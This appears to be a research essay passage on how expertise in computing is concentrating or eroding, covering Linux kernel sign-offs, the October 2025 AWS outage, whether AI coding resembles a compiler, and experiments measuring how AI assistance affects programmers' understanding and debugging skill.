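Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, but it enters only if a maintainer, a developer responsible for part of the code, accepts it and adds a sign-off. Sign-offs are therefore a better indicator of who holds the expertise than the number of authors. In release 6.19, maintainers employed by Meta added 11.8 percent of the sign-offs and those employed by Google added 9.9 percent, though the two companies' employees wrote only 2.6 and 7.7 percent of the changes, respectively. Corbet attributes Meta's difference to its employing maintainers who handle many changes written elsewhere.

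More than a fifth of the sign-offs thus come from two companies with enormous data centres, which looks like concentration, though the companies are not quite the ones you would expect from the argument about the cloud. Meta runs its data centres mostly for its own services, and Amazon is not among the top twenty employers in 6.19 by either sign-offs or changes. The chip designers Intel and Arm come just behind Google in sign-offs. Corbet knew of 227 employers that supported work on the release, and Bootlin, a small engineering company, came twentieth by number of changes. A customer or regulator who wanted independent advice on the Linux kernel could find it in many places.

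The concentration is much stronger when measured by person than by company. The twenty busiest authors wrote less than 18 percent of the changes in 6.19, while the twenty busiest maintainers added nearly half of the sign-offs. Two of those maintainers, Jakub Kicinski and Mark Brown, together added almost 15 percent. Each maintainer knows one area in great detail, so the project could have thousands of contributors and still depend on one or two people for part of the code.

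Many of these people have done this work for a long time. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux as a student in 1991 and still makes the final decisions, is 56 and has acknowledged that the maintainers are getting older. Kuninori Morimoto, who wrote the most changes in Linux 6.19, first contributed in 2008. There does not seem to be a systematic survey of maintainers' ages, so it is hard to say how many are likely to retire at about the same time.

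In January 2026 the Linux kernel project added a continuity plan to its documentation. If Torvalds and the others who control the main copy of the code can no longer do the work or arrange a handover, an organiser must start a discussion within 72 hours among the people invited to the latest annual maintainers' meeting. The community should hear about the next steps within two weeks. The plan names no successor, but when Torvalds took a break in 2018, another maintainer finished the release then in progress without much trouble.

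The plan is sensible, but it solves the easier problem of who would take over Torvalds's last step, which is to combine work that more than a hundred maintainers have already checked. Several people know how to do that. The plan does not cover what happens if the only person who understands some old and obscure part of the Linux kernel becomes unavailable.

#### The newcomers of 2026

Since release 7.0 in April 2026, many more people have been contributing to Linux for the first time. Bootlin's *Linux 7.1 was released* describes the increase as a trend and calls 7.1 one of the largest releases in the project's history. AI is an obvious possible cause, because coding assistants can help people prepare changes to code they only partly understand, but LWN calls the explanations for the increase in 7.0 "all guesswork". Contributors are supposed to tag changes they made with AI tools. Only 31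 changes in 7.0 had the tag, though LWN believes many people leave it out. LWN is more confident that Linux will not run out of developers soon.

The amount of work has grown as well. New features enter at the start of each development cycle, during a period called the merge window. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 changes in that period alone, whereas the whole of 6.19 had 14,344. (The larger figure may include some bookkeeping entries that Corbet leaves out.) Rudra's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (2026) reports that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only cause. Another possible reason is that people want to get their work into 7.4 because they expect it to receive long-term support. Torvalds had been more willing to credit AI in August, when TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are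 now the status quo* reported that he attributed a large number of fixes to AI review tools.

It is too early to count the newcomers as experts. If they behave like the 5.x group, about one in five will still be contributing several years from now. They may do better, since an assistant could help them through the discouraging early stages, or worse, if many came only because the assistant made a single contribution easy. Corbet's test of the 5.x newcomers cannot be repeated for this group before about 2029. Meanwhile, all their changes go to the maintainers, whose number has probably not risen nearly as fast.

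### Data centres, chips and mainframes

Premise 1 predicts that customers will lose the most skill in hardware, but the statistics are also weakest there. The closest available figure to a count of data-centre staff is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast for an industry that includes computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. The bureau expects the industry to add 120,400 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 25.1 percent, from about 480,000 to 600,000. Those jobs include salespeople and accountants as well as the technicians who replace broken machines. Even so, an industry that runs computers for other companies is growing fast while those companies employ fewer people to look after their own.

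The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no exact category for chip engineers either. It counts them among computer hardware engineers, who design processors, circuit boards and other parts. This group held 78,100 jobs in 2022, and the bureau expected that to rise to 81,600 by 2032. It is small compared with administrators, and its median pay was $161,740 in May 2025, compared with $109,470 for computing jobs in general. Customers who moved to the cloud had never designed their own processors, so they had no chip designers to lose. If anything, the cloud has created work for these engineers at suppliers, because Amazon and Google now design some of the chips in their data centres.

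Mainframes show what can happen when a platform goes out of fashion but stays in use. Many banks and governments still use these large central computers to run programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Universities mostly stopped teaching COBOL, and the people who wrote the programs began to retire. In April 2020, when the pandemic had put so many people out of work that New Jersey's benefits system could not handle the claims, the state's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

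The appeal became the standard example of a lost computing skill, but the historian Mar Hicks later argued that the COBOL programs had largely held up and that the problem was the newer website people used to file claims. States had also cut the staff who maintained the older programs. If this is right, COBOL expertise may well have declined, but the episode is poor evidence that a lack of it caused the failure.

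### Did departing staff slow the repair of the October 2025 outage?

Something similar may have happened in the most prominent recent cloud failure. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Amazon traced the fault to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS runs several copies of the software that keeps these addresses current. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB with no address, so programs could not reach it.

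Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, argued in The Register that AWS had lost too many of the people who would have recognised the problem quickly. He noted that 75 minutes passed before AWS publicly narrowed the fault to one service. He also cited Amazon's layoffs, reports on how many employees leave when Amazon wants to keep them, and a former AWS engineer's 2023 warning that departures would lead to more large failures.

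The argument is plausible, particularly because knowing where to look first is largely tacit knowledge. But the 75 minutes are weak evidence for it, because the figure is based on what AWS told the public. According to Amazon's later account, its engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began.

Fifty minutes is also not obviously slow by AWS's earlier standards. In November 2020, before the layoffs that Quinn mentions, another AWS service failed in the same region. Amazon reported that the first alarms went off at 5:15 in the morning and that engineers confirmed the cause at 9:39, almost four and a half hours later. They had added servers to a large group. Each server kept a thread, a separate strand of work, for every other server in the group, so the addition pushed all of them over a thread limit set in the operating system. Engineers first suspected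 a memory problem. This was a leak in Spolsky's sense, and experienced people took hours to find it. The case shows that a diagnosis can be slow without a wave of departures, though the two faults were different, so comparing them does not show that AWS has become faster.

The later part of the 2025 outage might be a better place to look for the effects of lost experience. Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until early the next afternoon. The system that keeps track of AWS's physical servers had built up more work than it could clear, and Amazon says it had no established procedure for recovering. Engineers tried several things before finding that they had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. A veteran might have thought of this sooner, but it is equally possible that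 no veteran had ever seen the problem.

To decide whether the departures affected the response, an investigator would need to know who was on duty, how long they had worked on these systems, and how quickly similar teams had dealt with similar faults before the departures. Amazon has this information but has not published it. Its customers employ many capable engineers, but those engineers could not see the system that failed or judge whether its staff were still good enough.

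### Thinning or concentration?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than premise 1. Companies that moved to the cloud have probably lost people who understood physical servers and networks, and the best evidence of this is the fall in network support jobs. The fall in the number of administrators is weaker evidence, because an unknown part of it is a change of job title. In operating systems, the total number of people involved has not fallen, at least for Linux, although the code has grown faster than the number of developers since 2017.

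Concentration fits the pattern better, but nobody has measured it directly. The bureau's statistics do not show how many network experts work for AWS, Microsoft or Google. The work these companies have taken on, the growth of the hosting industry and the bureau's explanation of where network support is going all suggest that they employ a great many. In the Linux kernel, where anyone can check, expertise is spread across many companies and depends heavily on a few people.

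Premise 1 would therefore be more accurate as "fewer people *outside the supplier* come to understand a hidden layer." That is still a problem for an outside auditor, who may have nobody independent to ask. But the cloud is a fairly mild precedent for the overall loss of expertise, because providers had to keep people who understood the machines well enough to repair them, and those people trained others. When a company hands its lower-layer work to an AI system instead, the supplier may have no comparable engineers who do that work by hand.

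## Is AI-assisted engineering a new layer, like a compiler?

People who think AI will do no lasting harm to engineers' skills usually compare it to the compiler, the program that turns written code into machine instructions, rather than to the cloud. Engineers once wrote those instructions themselves, later only read them, and eventually mostly stopped reading them, and the profession lost little. If AI is the next compiler, premise 2 is true but fairly harmless, because engineers will stop reading program code and spend the time on something more useful. Whether the comparison works depends on whether the reasons it was safe to stop reading the compiler's output also apply to AI.

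### The resistance to FORTRAN

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine instructions, either directly or in assembly language. Tools for "automatic programming" existed, but John Backus of IBM recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that they slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Programmers concluded that no machine could write an efficient program. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), Backus called them a "priesthood" that welcomed simple aids for clerical work and treated anything more ambitious with "hostility and derision". Two programmers at MIT had a working compiler for algebraic formulas by January 1954, but other programmers mostly ignored it.

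Backus was hardly neutral, and admitted as much. But the sceptics had a point, because the tools they knew really were slow.

The case for FORTRAN was economic. Programmers cost a computing centre at least as much as its computer, and up to half of the computer's time went on debugging. If the two costs were equal, programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the total. Backus thought programmers might still reject a compiler whose programs ran half as fast as handwritten ones, so the team worked mainly on making the compiled programs fast.

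IBM distributed the compiler in April 1957 to every site that had its 704 computer. The compiler had many bugs, which customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone. A coordinator passed each report to the people responsible for that section, then sent correction cards to every site. By late 1958, about eighteen months after the release, the resistance had largely collapsed. According to Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, FORTRAN was by then thought to produce over half the instructions at about sixty sites, and it had cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter of what it had been.

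These early users could check the compiler's output. They could request it in symbolic form and change it by hand, and IBM sent each site a full listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick. The compiler often rearranged calculations in ways that astonished even its developers, but whoever had written the relevant section could explain what it had done.

### Why it was safe to stop reading

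Speed and cost explain why programmers adopted compilers, but not why they could stop checking the output. Four conditions seem to have made that reasonable:

1. The input has a fixed meaning, so people can agree on whether the output is right.
2. The output is repeatable: the same input gives the same result.
3. People test the translator independently of any one user's project.
4. When something goes wrong, people can trace the error to a place and fix it there.

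Compilers meet all four, though less completely than most programmers assume. The 1999 standard for the C language, for example, leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. Google's Native Client developers found that routine tidying of some C code had introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler had then turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

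The best evidence on independent testing comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers built Csmith, which writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and so have only one correct result. Each program ends by printing a number that summarises its calculations. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If two versions printed the same number and a third printed a different one, the compiler that produced the third was probably wrong.

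One of the bugs they found shows how basic the mistakes could be. A short function asked whether 1 is greater than 255, and a version of the compiler GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux produced code that answered yes. (In a single byte, 255 has the same bits as −1, which may be how the mistake arose.)

Over three years Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find and report more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some used for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), Csmith had found 481 bugs by November 2013, and about 120 of them produced wrong code. Most of the others crashed the compiler, so users would have noticed them.

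The results also show that anyone who audits software by looking at its tests can miss bugs, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. Random programs had exposed dozens of bugs in GCC that its own tests missed, yet adding 10,000 random programs to those tests raised the share of GCC's lines that they ran only from 75.1 to 75.6 percent.

Compilers improved under this pressure. In an experiment with a million random programs, one version of the LLVM compiler generated wrong code in 7.5 percent of tests, while the version four releases later did so in 0.0002 percent. Part of the improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so the later version's error rate may be higher on programs unlike Csmith's.

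CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that its central parts preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in parts the proof did not cover, and the main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. Two other bugs arose because the proof, though sound, relied on a description of the chip that left out a limit on the size of a number. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong code from the version under development in early 2011, and CompCert was the only compiler in the study with that record.

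Compilers also do well on the fourth condition. *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Zhang and Su, 2016) could examine about 50,000 bugs and 30,000 fixes because both projects keep public records.

### A contractor and a coding agent

A company that hires a contractor to write a program also gets code from a description, so the contractor makes a useful second comparison.

| Condition | Compiler | Human contractor | AI coding agent |
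|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | Yes, with known exceptions | No, but can ask questions | No, but can ask questions |
| Repeatable output | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Independent tests | Of the compiler itself | Of past work and the delivered code | Of the model on benchmarks and the delivered code |
| Traceable errors | To a line of the compiler | To a line of the delivered code and its author | To a line of the delivered code, rarely to a cause in the model |

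By these conditions, an agent resembles the contractor much more than the compiler. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's ordinary descriptions of programming tasks omit a lot, and that incidental text, such as a "to do" comment in the existing code, measurably changes what a model writes. Removing all randomness from the model would therefore not make it behave like a compiler, because the same request could still lead to quite different code in two slightly different projects.

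Csmith's method does not carry over easily either. Three agents asked for a booking page will write three different pages, and the differences do not show which, if any, is faulty. Agreement between agents would also be weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but they mention an earlier experiment in which programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes. Models trained on similar code may well share mistakes too.

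Some jobs avoid these problems. The software developer Martin Fowler reports in *Fragments* (2026) that one group produced a 70,000-line copy of the GNU Cobol compiler in another language, Rust, in three days. Fowler takes this as a sign of how well language models move existing code to a new platform. He concludes that good regression tests, which check that a program still behaves as it did before, are extremely valuable. In a job like this, the group can check the new program by comparing it with the old one, without reading every line. So an agent can come close to meeting the conditions on one task and fall far short on the next, when someone asks for a new feature in a paragraph of English.

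### A new kind of abstraction, or a fast colleague?

Fowler is also the best-known advocate of the comparison with early programming languages. *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* (2025) predicts that AI will change programming about as much as the move from assembly language did, and more than any later language or framework. But Fowler notes that a FORTRAN function compiled a hundred times has exactly the same bugs each time, whereas a stored prompt may behave differently tomorrow (quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*). A colleague of Fowler's described this as moving "sideways into non-determinism".

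One reply, made in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, is that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, using specifications, tests and feedback. TCP, for example, can resend lost pieces of a message because it detects when they are missing. The reply works for AI where somebody has an equally clear way to recognise a wrong result, so the first and third conditions still matter.

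A simpler reason to worry less about repeatability is that programmers who use AI generally keep the generated code, ship it and forget the prompt. With a compiler, they keep the source code and regenerate the machine instructions whenever they like. Once the AI-generated code exists, it no longer varies, and its meaning is as definite as that of code a person typed.

This supports Fowler's case in one way and weakens it in another. If the next engineer to change the program opens the code instead of the prompt, AI is more like a very fast colleague working on the existing layer than a new layer. FORTRAN's first users were in a similar position when they altered the compiler's output by hand. A compiler becomes a layer when people stop doing that. The same test seems right for AI, which makes it a layer for engineers who no longer read the code it writes.

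The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra doubted that English could ever serve as the interface to a computer. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, attacks the assumption that an interface divides a fixed amount of work between person and machine. A badly chosen interface can make more work for both. Dijkstra considered formal symbols a privilege because their rules exclude many kinds of nonsense, whereas ordinary language makes it easy to write nonsense that nobody notices. He guessed that if people could instruct computers only in their native language, they would spend their effort working back towards a formal system.

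Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. That now looks wrong, since many people with no training get working programs by asking for them. His guess about formality has held up better. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build an application with AI. The developers wrote plans into files for the agent to read, split the plans into phases that needed approval, and in some teams installed shared instructions on every computer so that the agent would follow the house style. These files are an attempt to make the input's meaning more definite, though they are still in English and the researchers found that teams rarely check whether they work.

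Even if AI counts as an abstraction, it is a leaky one that sometimes requires engineers to work in the layers below. *Perspective on the Role of AI in Shaping Human Cognitive Development* (Abbosh, Al-Anbuky et al., 2025) treats generative AI as a new level of abstraction and describes using it to build a simulator for wireless sensor networks. The AI set up network connections incorrectly and wrote functions that never ran when they should have. Experts had to work at the protocol level to fix both problems. This is a single illustrative case with 2025 tools, and newer agents might well avoid these particular errors.

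### Hiding every layer at once

The cloud hid the physical machines and networks, but a company's programmers still had to understand their own program. An AI agent can write the program, configure the operating system, set the network rules and speed up a GPU kernel, all from one request. It can therefore hide the layer the engineer is paid to understand as well as everything beneath it, which no earlier platform shift did. A programmer who moved from assembly language to FORTRAN stopped thinking about the machine's registers and thought harder about the calculation. An engineer who delegates the whole task to an agent may not have to think hard about any layer.

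Yet AI-written code is easier to inspect than a cloud service. A cloud provider decides what stays hidden, so a customer of a managed database cannot inspect the provider's switches, however much the customer knows. A coding agent's output is in the company's own files, where an engineer can read it or ask the agent to explain any part, from the web page down to the processor's cache. How much stays hidden therefore depends a good deal on whether engineers choose to look. Engineers who do this habitually might end up understanding more layers than a specialist of twenty years ago, though whether people actually learn from such explanations is a separate question about skill formation. The explanations can also be wrong, and the people who most need them are the least able to tell.

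### How closely developers read generated code

In a survey by Latif and colleagues of 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, only 25.0 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8 percent said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2 percent said they skimmed it or just ran it.

Other surveys seem more reassuring. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found that 89.8 percent of 137 professionals, also in Bangladesh, regularly verified generated code, and 78.1 percent used manual review. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 professionals, 54 novices and 54 non-developers. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked AI code before using it, and the only respondents who reported never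 checking were non-developers. These results are compatible with the first survey, because developers who read quickly and expect to miss something can truthfully say they verify the code.

That kind of checking lets a lot through. All but one of the 116 respondents had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1 percent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand. Most programmers have presumably also accepted a colleague's bug at some point, which makes the first figure less alarming. The second matters more for auditing, because the engineer responsible may not be able to explain the solution.

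Experienced programmers read more carefully. Among people with up to seven years of experience, between about 10 and 13 percent read every line. The share was 50 percent for those with eight to fifteen years and 53 percent for those with more than fifteen, though these groups were small (13 of 26 people and 8 of 15). Careful reading may come with experience, in which case today's juniors will pick it up, or the more experienced group may have learned it by programming without AI, in which case many juniors won't. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Results from Fawzy and colleagues hint at the second. People who did more programming without AI checked AI code more often, and once the analysis accounted for how people worked, their experience group no longer predicted how often they checked.

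All of this comes from volunteers describing their own habits. Fowler complained in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025) that early surveys of AI coding ignored how people use the tools. That matters here because reading every line is much harder when AI writes a whole feature than when it completes a single line. One senior developer in the study by Latif and colleagues described large projects in which Claude usually wrote and submitted both the code and its unit tests. The tests were therefore not independent of the code, and the developer checked the result by hand before it was merged.

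Closer reading might not be enough anyway. Joshi and Fowler (2025) argue in *Conversation* that programmers work out a design largely by writing the code, so when reviewing generated code, "you miss the deep thinking that happens when you are coding yourself." They are less worried about generated code that applies a design the programmers have already settled.

Premise 2 is therefore true of some engineers but not yet of others. The three in ten who skim the code or simply run it already treat it much as programmers treat machine instructions. But they lack most of the conditions that made this safe with compilers, so the history of compilers is not good evidence that their practice is safe. The engineers who still read the code are using a new tool at the same layer as before.

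### Managers who never read the code

Managers have always relied on their teams' code without reading it, and the software industry has done well enough. It is fair to ask why engineers should not now rely on an agent's code in the same way.

A manager could skip the code because the programmer who wrote it knew it. The programmer of a payment system, for example, had thought about what happens when a card fails halfway through a purchase, and could explain that decision or be called in at night to fix the system. The programmer also had a reputation to protect. If an engineer also skips the code that a language model writes, nobody in the company knows it. Latif and colleagues point out that language models take no responsibility for the code they produce, so the developer remains answerable for work that the developer may not understand.

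For many programs this may be acceptable. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the old team and a failure would do little harm, it would be as foolish for a manager to require people to read the code as to require them to read a compiler's output. But when an auditor interviews an engineer who has not read the code for a safeguard, the auditor learns what the engineer asked for and still has to find out what the code does.

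## Does working with AI weaken debugging skill?

An auditor working out what unfamiliar code does is in much the same position as a programmer looking for a bug. If working with AI makes engineers worse at debugging, it probably makes them worse at auditing too. Researchers have run a fair number of relevant experiments, but nearly all of them test people who are learning something new, so they are about how people form skills. The evidence on whether existing skills atrophy comes mostly from doctors, accountants and pilots.

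### What debugging consists of

Katz and Anderson (1987) studied students debugging short LISP programs, and divided the work into understanding the program, testing it, locating the fault and repairing it. Locating the fault was the hard part, and students who had found it could usually repair it. They tended to search their own code by reasoning backwards from the wrong output, but to read other people's code forwards until they understood it. A programmer who debugs code written by an AI is, in effect, debugging other people's code.

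Programmers also have to find conditions that reliably reproduce the fault, because otherwise they can't tell whether a repair has worked. To locate the fault, they form a hypothesis about its cause, work out what else would be true if the hypothesis were right, and check.

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, asked 16 professional programmers to do this while thinking aloud. They worked on a COBOL program that printed a sales report grouped by branch, salesperson and customer. The program should have printed each number only when it changed. Vessey had deleted one line, and from the second branch onwards the report repeated all three numbers on every line. (Half the programmers got a version with the same kind of mistake in a different place.)

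A programmer can work out a lot from that output alone. The first branch looks right, so the printing code works at least some of the time. The trouble starts when the branch changes, which suggests that the program records the change and never clears that record. If so, a report on a single branch should print correctly. If it does, the programmer can skip most of the code and look for the place where the program should clear the record, which is where the deleted line belongs. A test with only one branch would also pass, so it would miss the fault.

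The programmers Vessey classed as experts read the code in chunks, groups of lines they recognised as doing one job. They looked over the whole program and worked out how its parts fitted together. Novices either dug into the first suspicious place or searched widely without seeing the system as a whole. In a conference paper with almost the same title, Vessey concluded that experts respond to the evidence in front of them, while early guesses about the cause hold novices back.

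This was a small exploratory study at one employer. Its finding that experts worked smoothly was also partly circular, because Vessey used smoothness to identify the experts. But the account of where expertise comes from is plausible. Programmers recognise chunks because they have seen similar code before, and Vessey cites an estimate that a typical programmer knows about 50,000 chunks. Expert debuggers' skill may come more from this specific knowledge than from a better general method. If so, people should develop the skill more slowly when they work through fewer programs and faults themselves.

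### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this most directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so any commercial interest would have favoured the opposite of what they found.

The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers, and all used the language Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and fetching records and handling any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and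 write complete answers. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI that asked them to find errors, read code and explain concepts.

Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738, so the gap was about three-quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77 percent of the people who worked without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.01).

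The AI group gained little in return. They finished somewhat sooner on average, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant, which partly explains why the group wasn't clearly faster. Everyone in the AI group finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The group without AI learned more even though some of them got through less of the material.

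The gap was largest on the debugging questions. This is weaker evidence than the overall score, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison and each type of question made up only part of a short quiz. They reasonably attribute the gap to the errors people ran into. The median person without AI met three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user.

Some of those errors taught people how Trio works. Calling certain Trio functions only prepares them to run, and the programmer has to add "await" to run them. Anyone who forgets gets a warning that the function "was never awaited" and has to work out what that means. The group without AI met far more of these errors, and the quiz covered the concepts behind them. This resembles Bainbridge's point that plant operators learned by using their knowledge and seeing whether it worked. But Shen and Tamkin did not vary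 the number of errors people met, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

#### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Pattern of use | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
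| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. The whole loss therefore came from half of the AI users. Those who relied on the AI for debugging scored lowest and took the longest.

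The patterns in this table may not have caused the differences in scores. Nobody assigned people to a pattern, so those who asked good conceptual questions may have been better programmers, and those who kept asking the AI for fixes may already have been struggling. The 86 percent is an average of only two people. People who copied out the AI's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

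### Understanding code one has just submitted

Later trials test more narrowly whether people understand, or even remember, the code they have just handed in. On this question, the results mostly agree.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year students at the University of New South Wales three exercises in the language C. Their analysis covers 55 students, who had either ChatGPT-4.5 or Google search with the AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the exercises and the search group 69 percent. But on ten questions about the work they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the search group 53 percent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent. The gap barely changed, which suggests that the ChatGPT users learned less to begin with rather than forgetting faster.

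Two days after the exercises, when asked to write down any line from their own submission, 41 percent of the ChatGPT group could not recall even part of one, compared with 4 percent of the search group. This question tested memory rather than debugging skill. The ChatGPT group also spent an average of only 16.4 minutes on the exercises, compared with 24.1 minutes for the others, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment does not show how the ChatGPT group would have done if they had spent the saved time studying their code.

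Most programmers now use agents that edit their files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested one by asking 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used the agent. The other used a chatbot deliberately limited so that it could not see their code and gave at most five lines of generic example code, so the study compared two kinds of AI. The agent users produced more accurate pages in less time, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a particular function was for (d > 0.8).

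Participants then had to extend the page, for example by adding a reset button, with only the limited chatbot for help. The agent users did slightly better, though not clearly so, and they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot users did better. An engineer who takes over a good program without understanding it may be in a similar position to the agent users.

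The trial also gives some evidence on whether reading AI-written code can replace writing it. Agent users who approved changes one file at a time answered 78 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, while those who let changes through automatically answered 62 percent. Even the careful readers scored below the chatbot users' average. The two agent groups had only seven and six people, and the careful readers knew somewhat more about web programming beforehand.

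Among students who used agents, beginners handed in code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood it less. No one could have told from the finished pages which students would be able to find a fault.

Working with AI affects professionals too, although the effect may be smaller. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people, including 14 professional developers, do one task with any AI tools they liked and another without. Median task completion was more than twice as high with AI, but the median share of correct answers about their own code was 87.5 percent, compared with 100 percent without AI. That loss is modest, and part of it may be because people who produced more code had more to remember. In the Bangladeshi study described earlier, Latif and colleagues found that developers understood code when they had written it or when it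 followed conventions they shared, and that seniority did not predict understanding.

### Studies that found no harm, or a gain

Studies of whole courses and lessons are much less discouraging than the evidence described so far. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 participants, most of them university students, who learned programming with or without AI and then took an exam. The average effect of AI was a gain of 0.14 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, too small to distinguish from zero.

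The results depended heavily on whether the exam allowed AI. The AI group did much better on exams that allowed it, with an effect of 0.76. On exams that did not, the effect was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The average effect on unaided skill could therefore be anything from a moderate loss to a small gain, but the loss in the Trio experiment was well outside that range. The pooled studies varied widely, though, and six of the ten did not assign students at random.

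Individual trials have also found no loss. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with 69 learners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator improved the code learners wrote during practice. On tests without the generator, taken immediately and a week later, learners who had used it and those who had not showed no significant difference in correctness. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested whether AI helped people understand existing code and found practically no difference in their quiz scores. However, most people answered most questions correctly, so the quiz may have been too easy to show either a benefit or a loss.

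The clearest learning gain from AI comes from outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. They also wrote better second essays, again without AI.

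Contractor and Reyes think the effect of AI on learning depends on whether it mostly teaches students or mostly does their work for them. In their experiment, 61 percent of the AI users mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, only 9 percent mainly had it write for them, and most of the rest did both. The students who had it write for them submitted better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the six patterns in the Trio experiment, but the two results agree.

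The instructions may explain why more people used AI to learn in one experiment than in the other. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and that their pay would depend on how well they did. The people learning Trio received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. Balepur and colleagues' students did not know that anyone would ask them about their code. An engineer with a deadline, whose employer counts finished features, works in conditions more like those of the programming trials. This suggests that whether the same tool improves or erodes skills depends partly on the conditions an employer chooses to set.

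Even people with a reason to learn may not benefit equally. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. If something similar happens in programming, AI would help experienced programmers, who need it least, and would not increase the supply of new experts.

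AI might also harm debugging by making people less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests they had come to expect immediate answers. The trials didn't include debugging, but some faults take days to find, and an engineer who gives up after an hour won't find them, however much they know.

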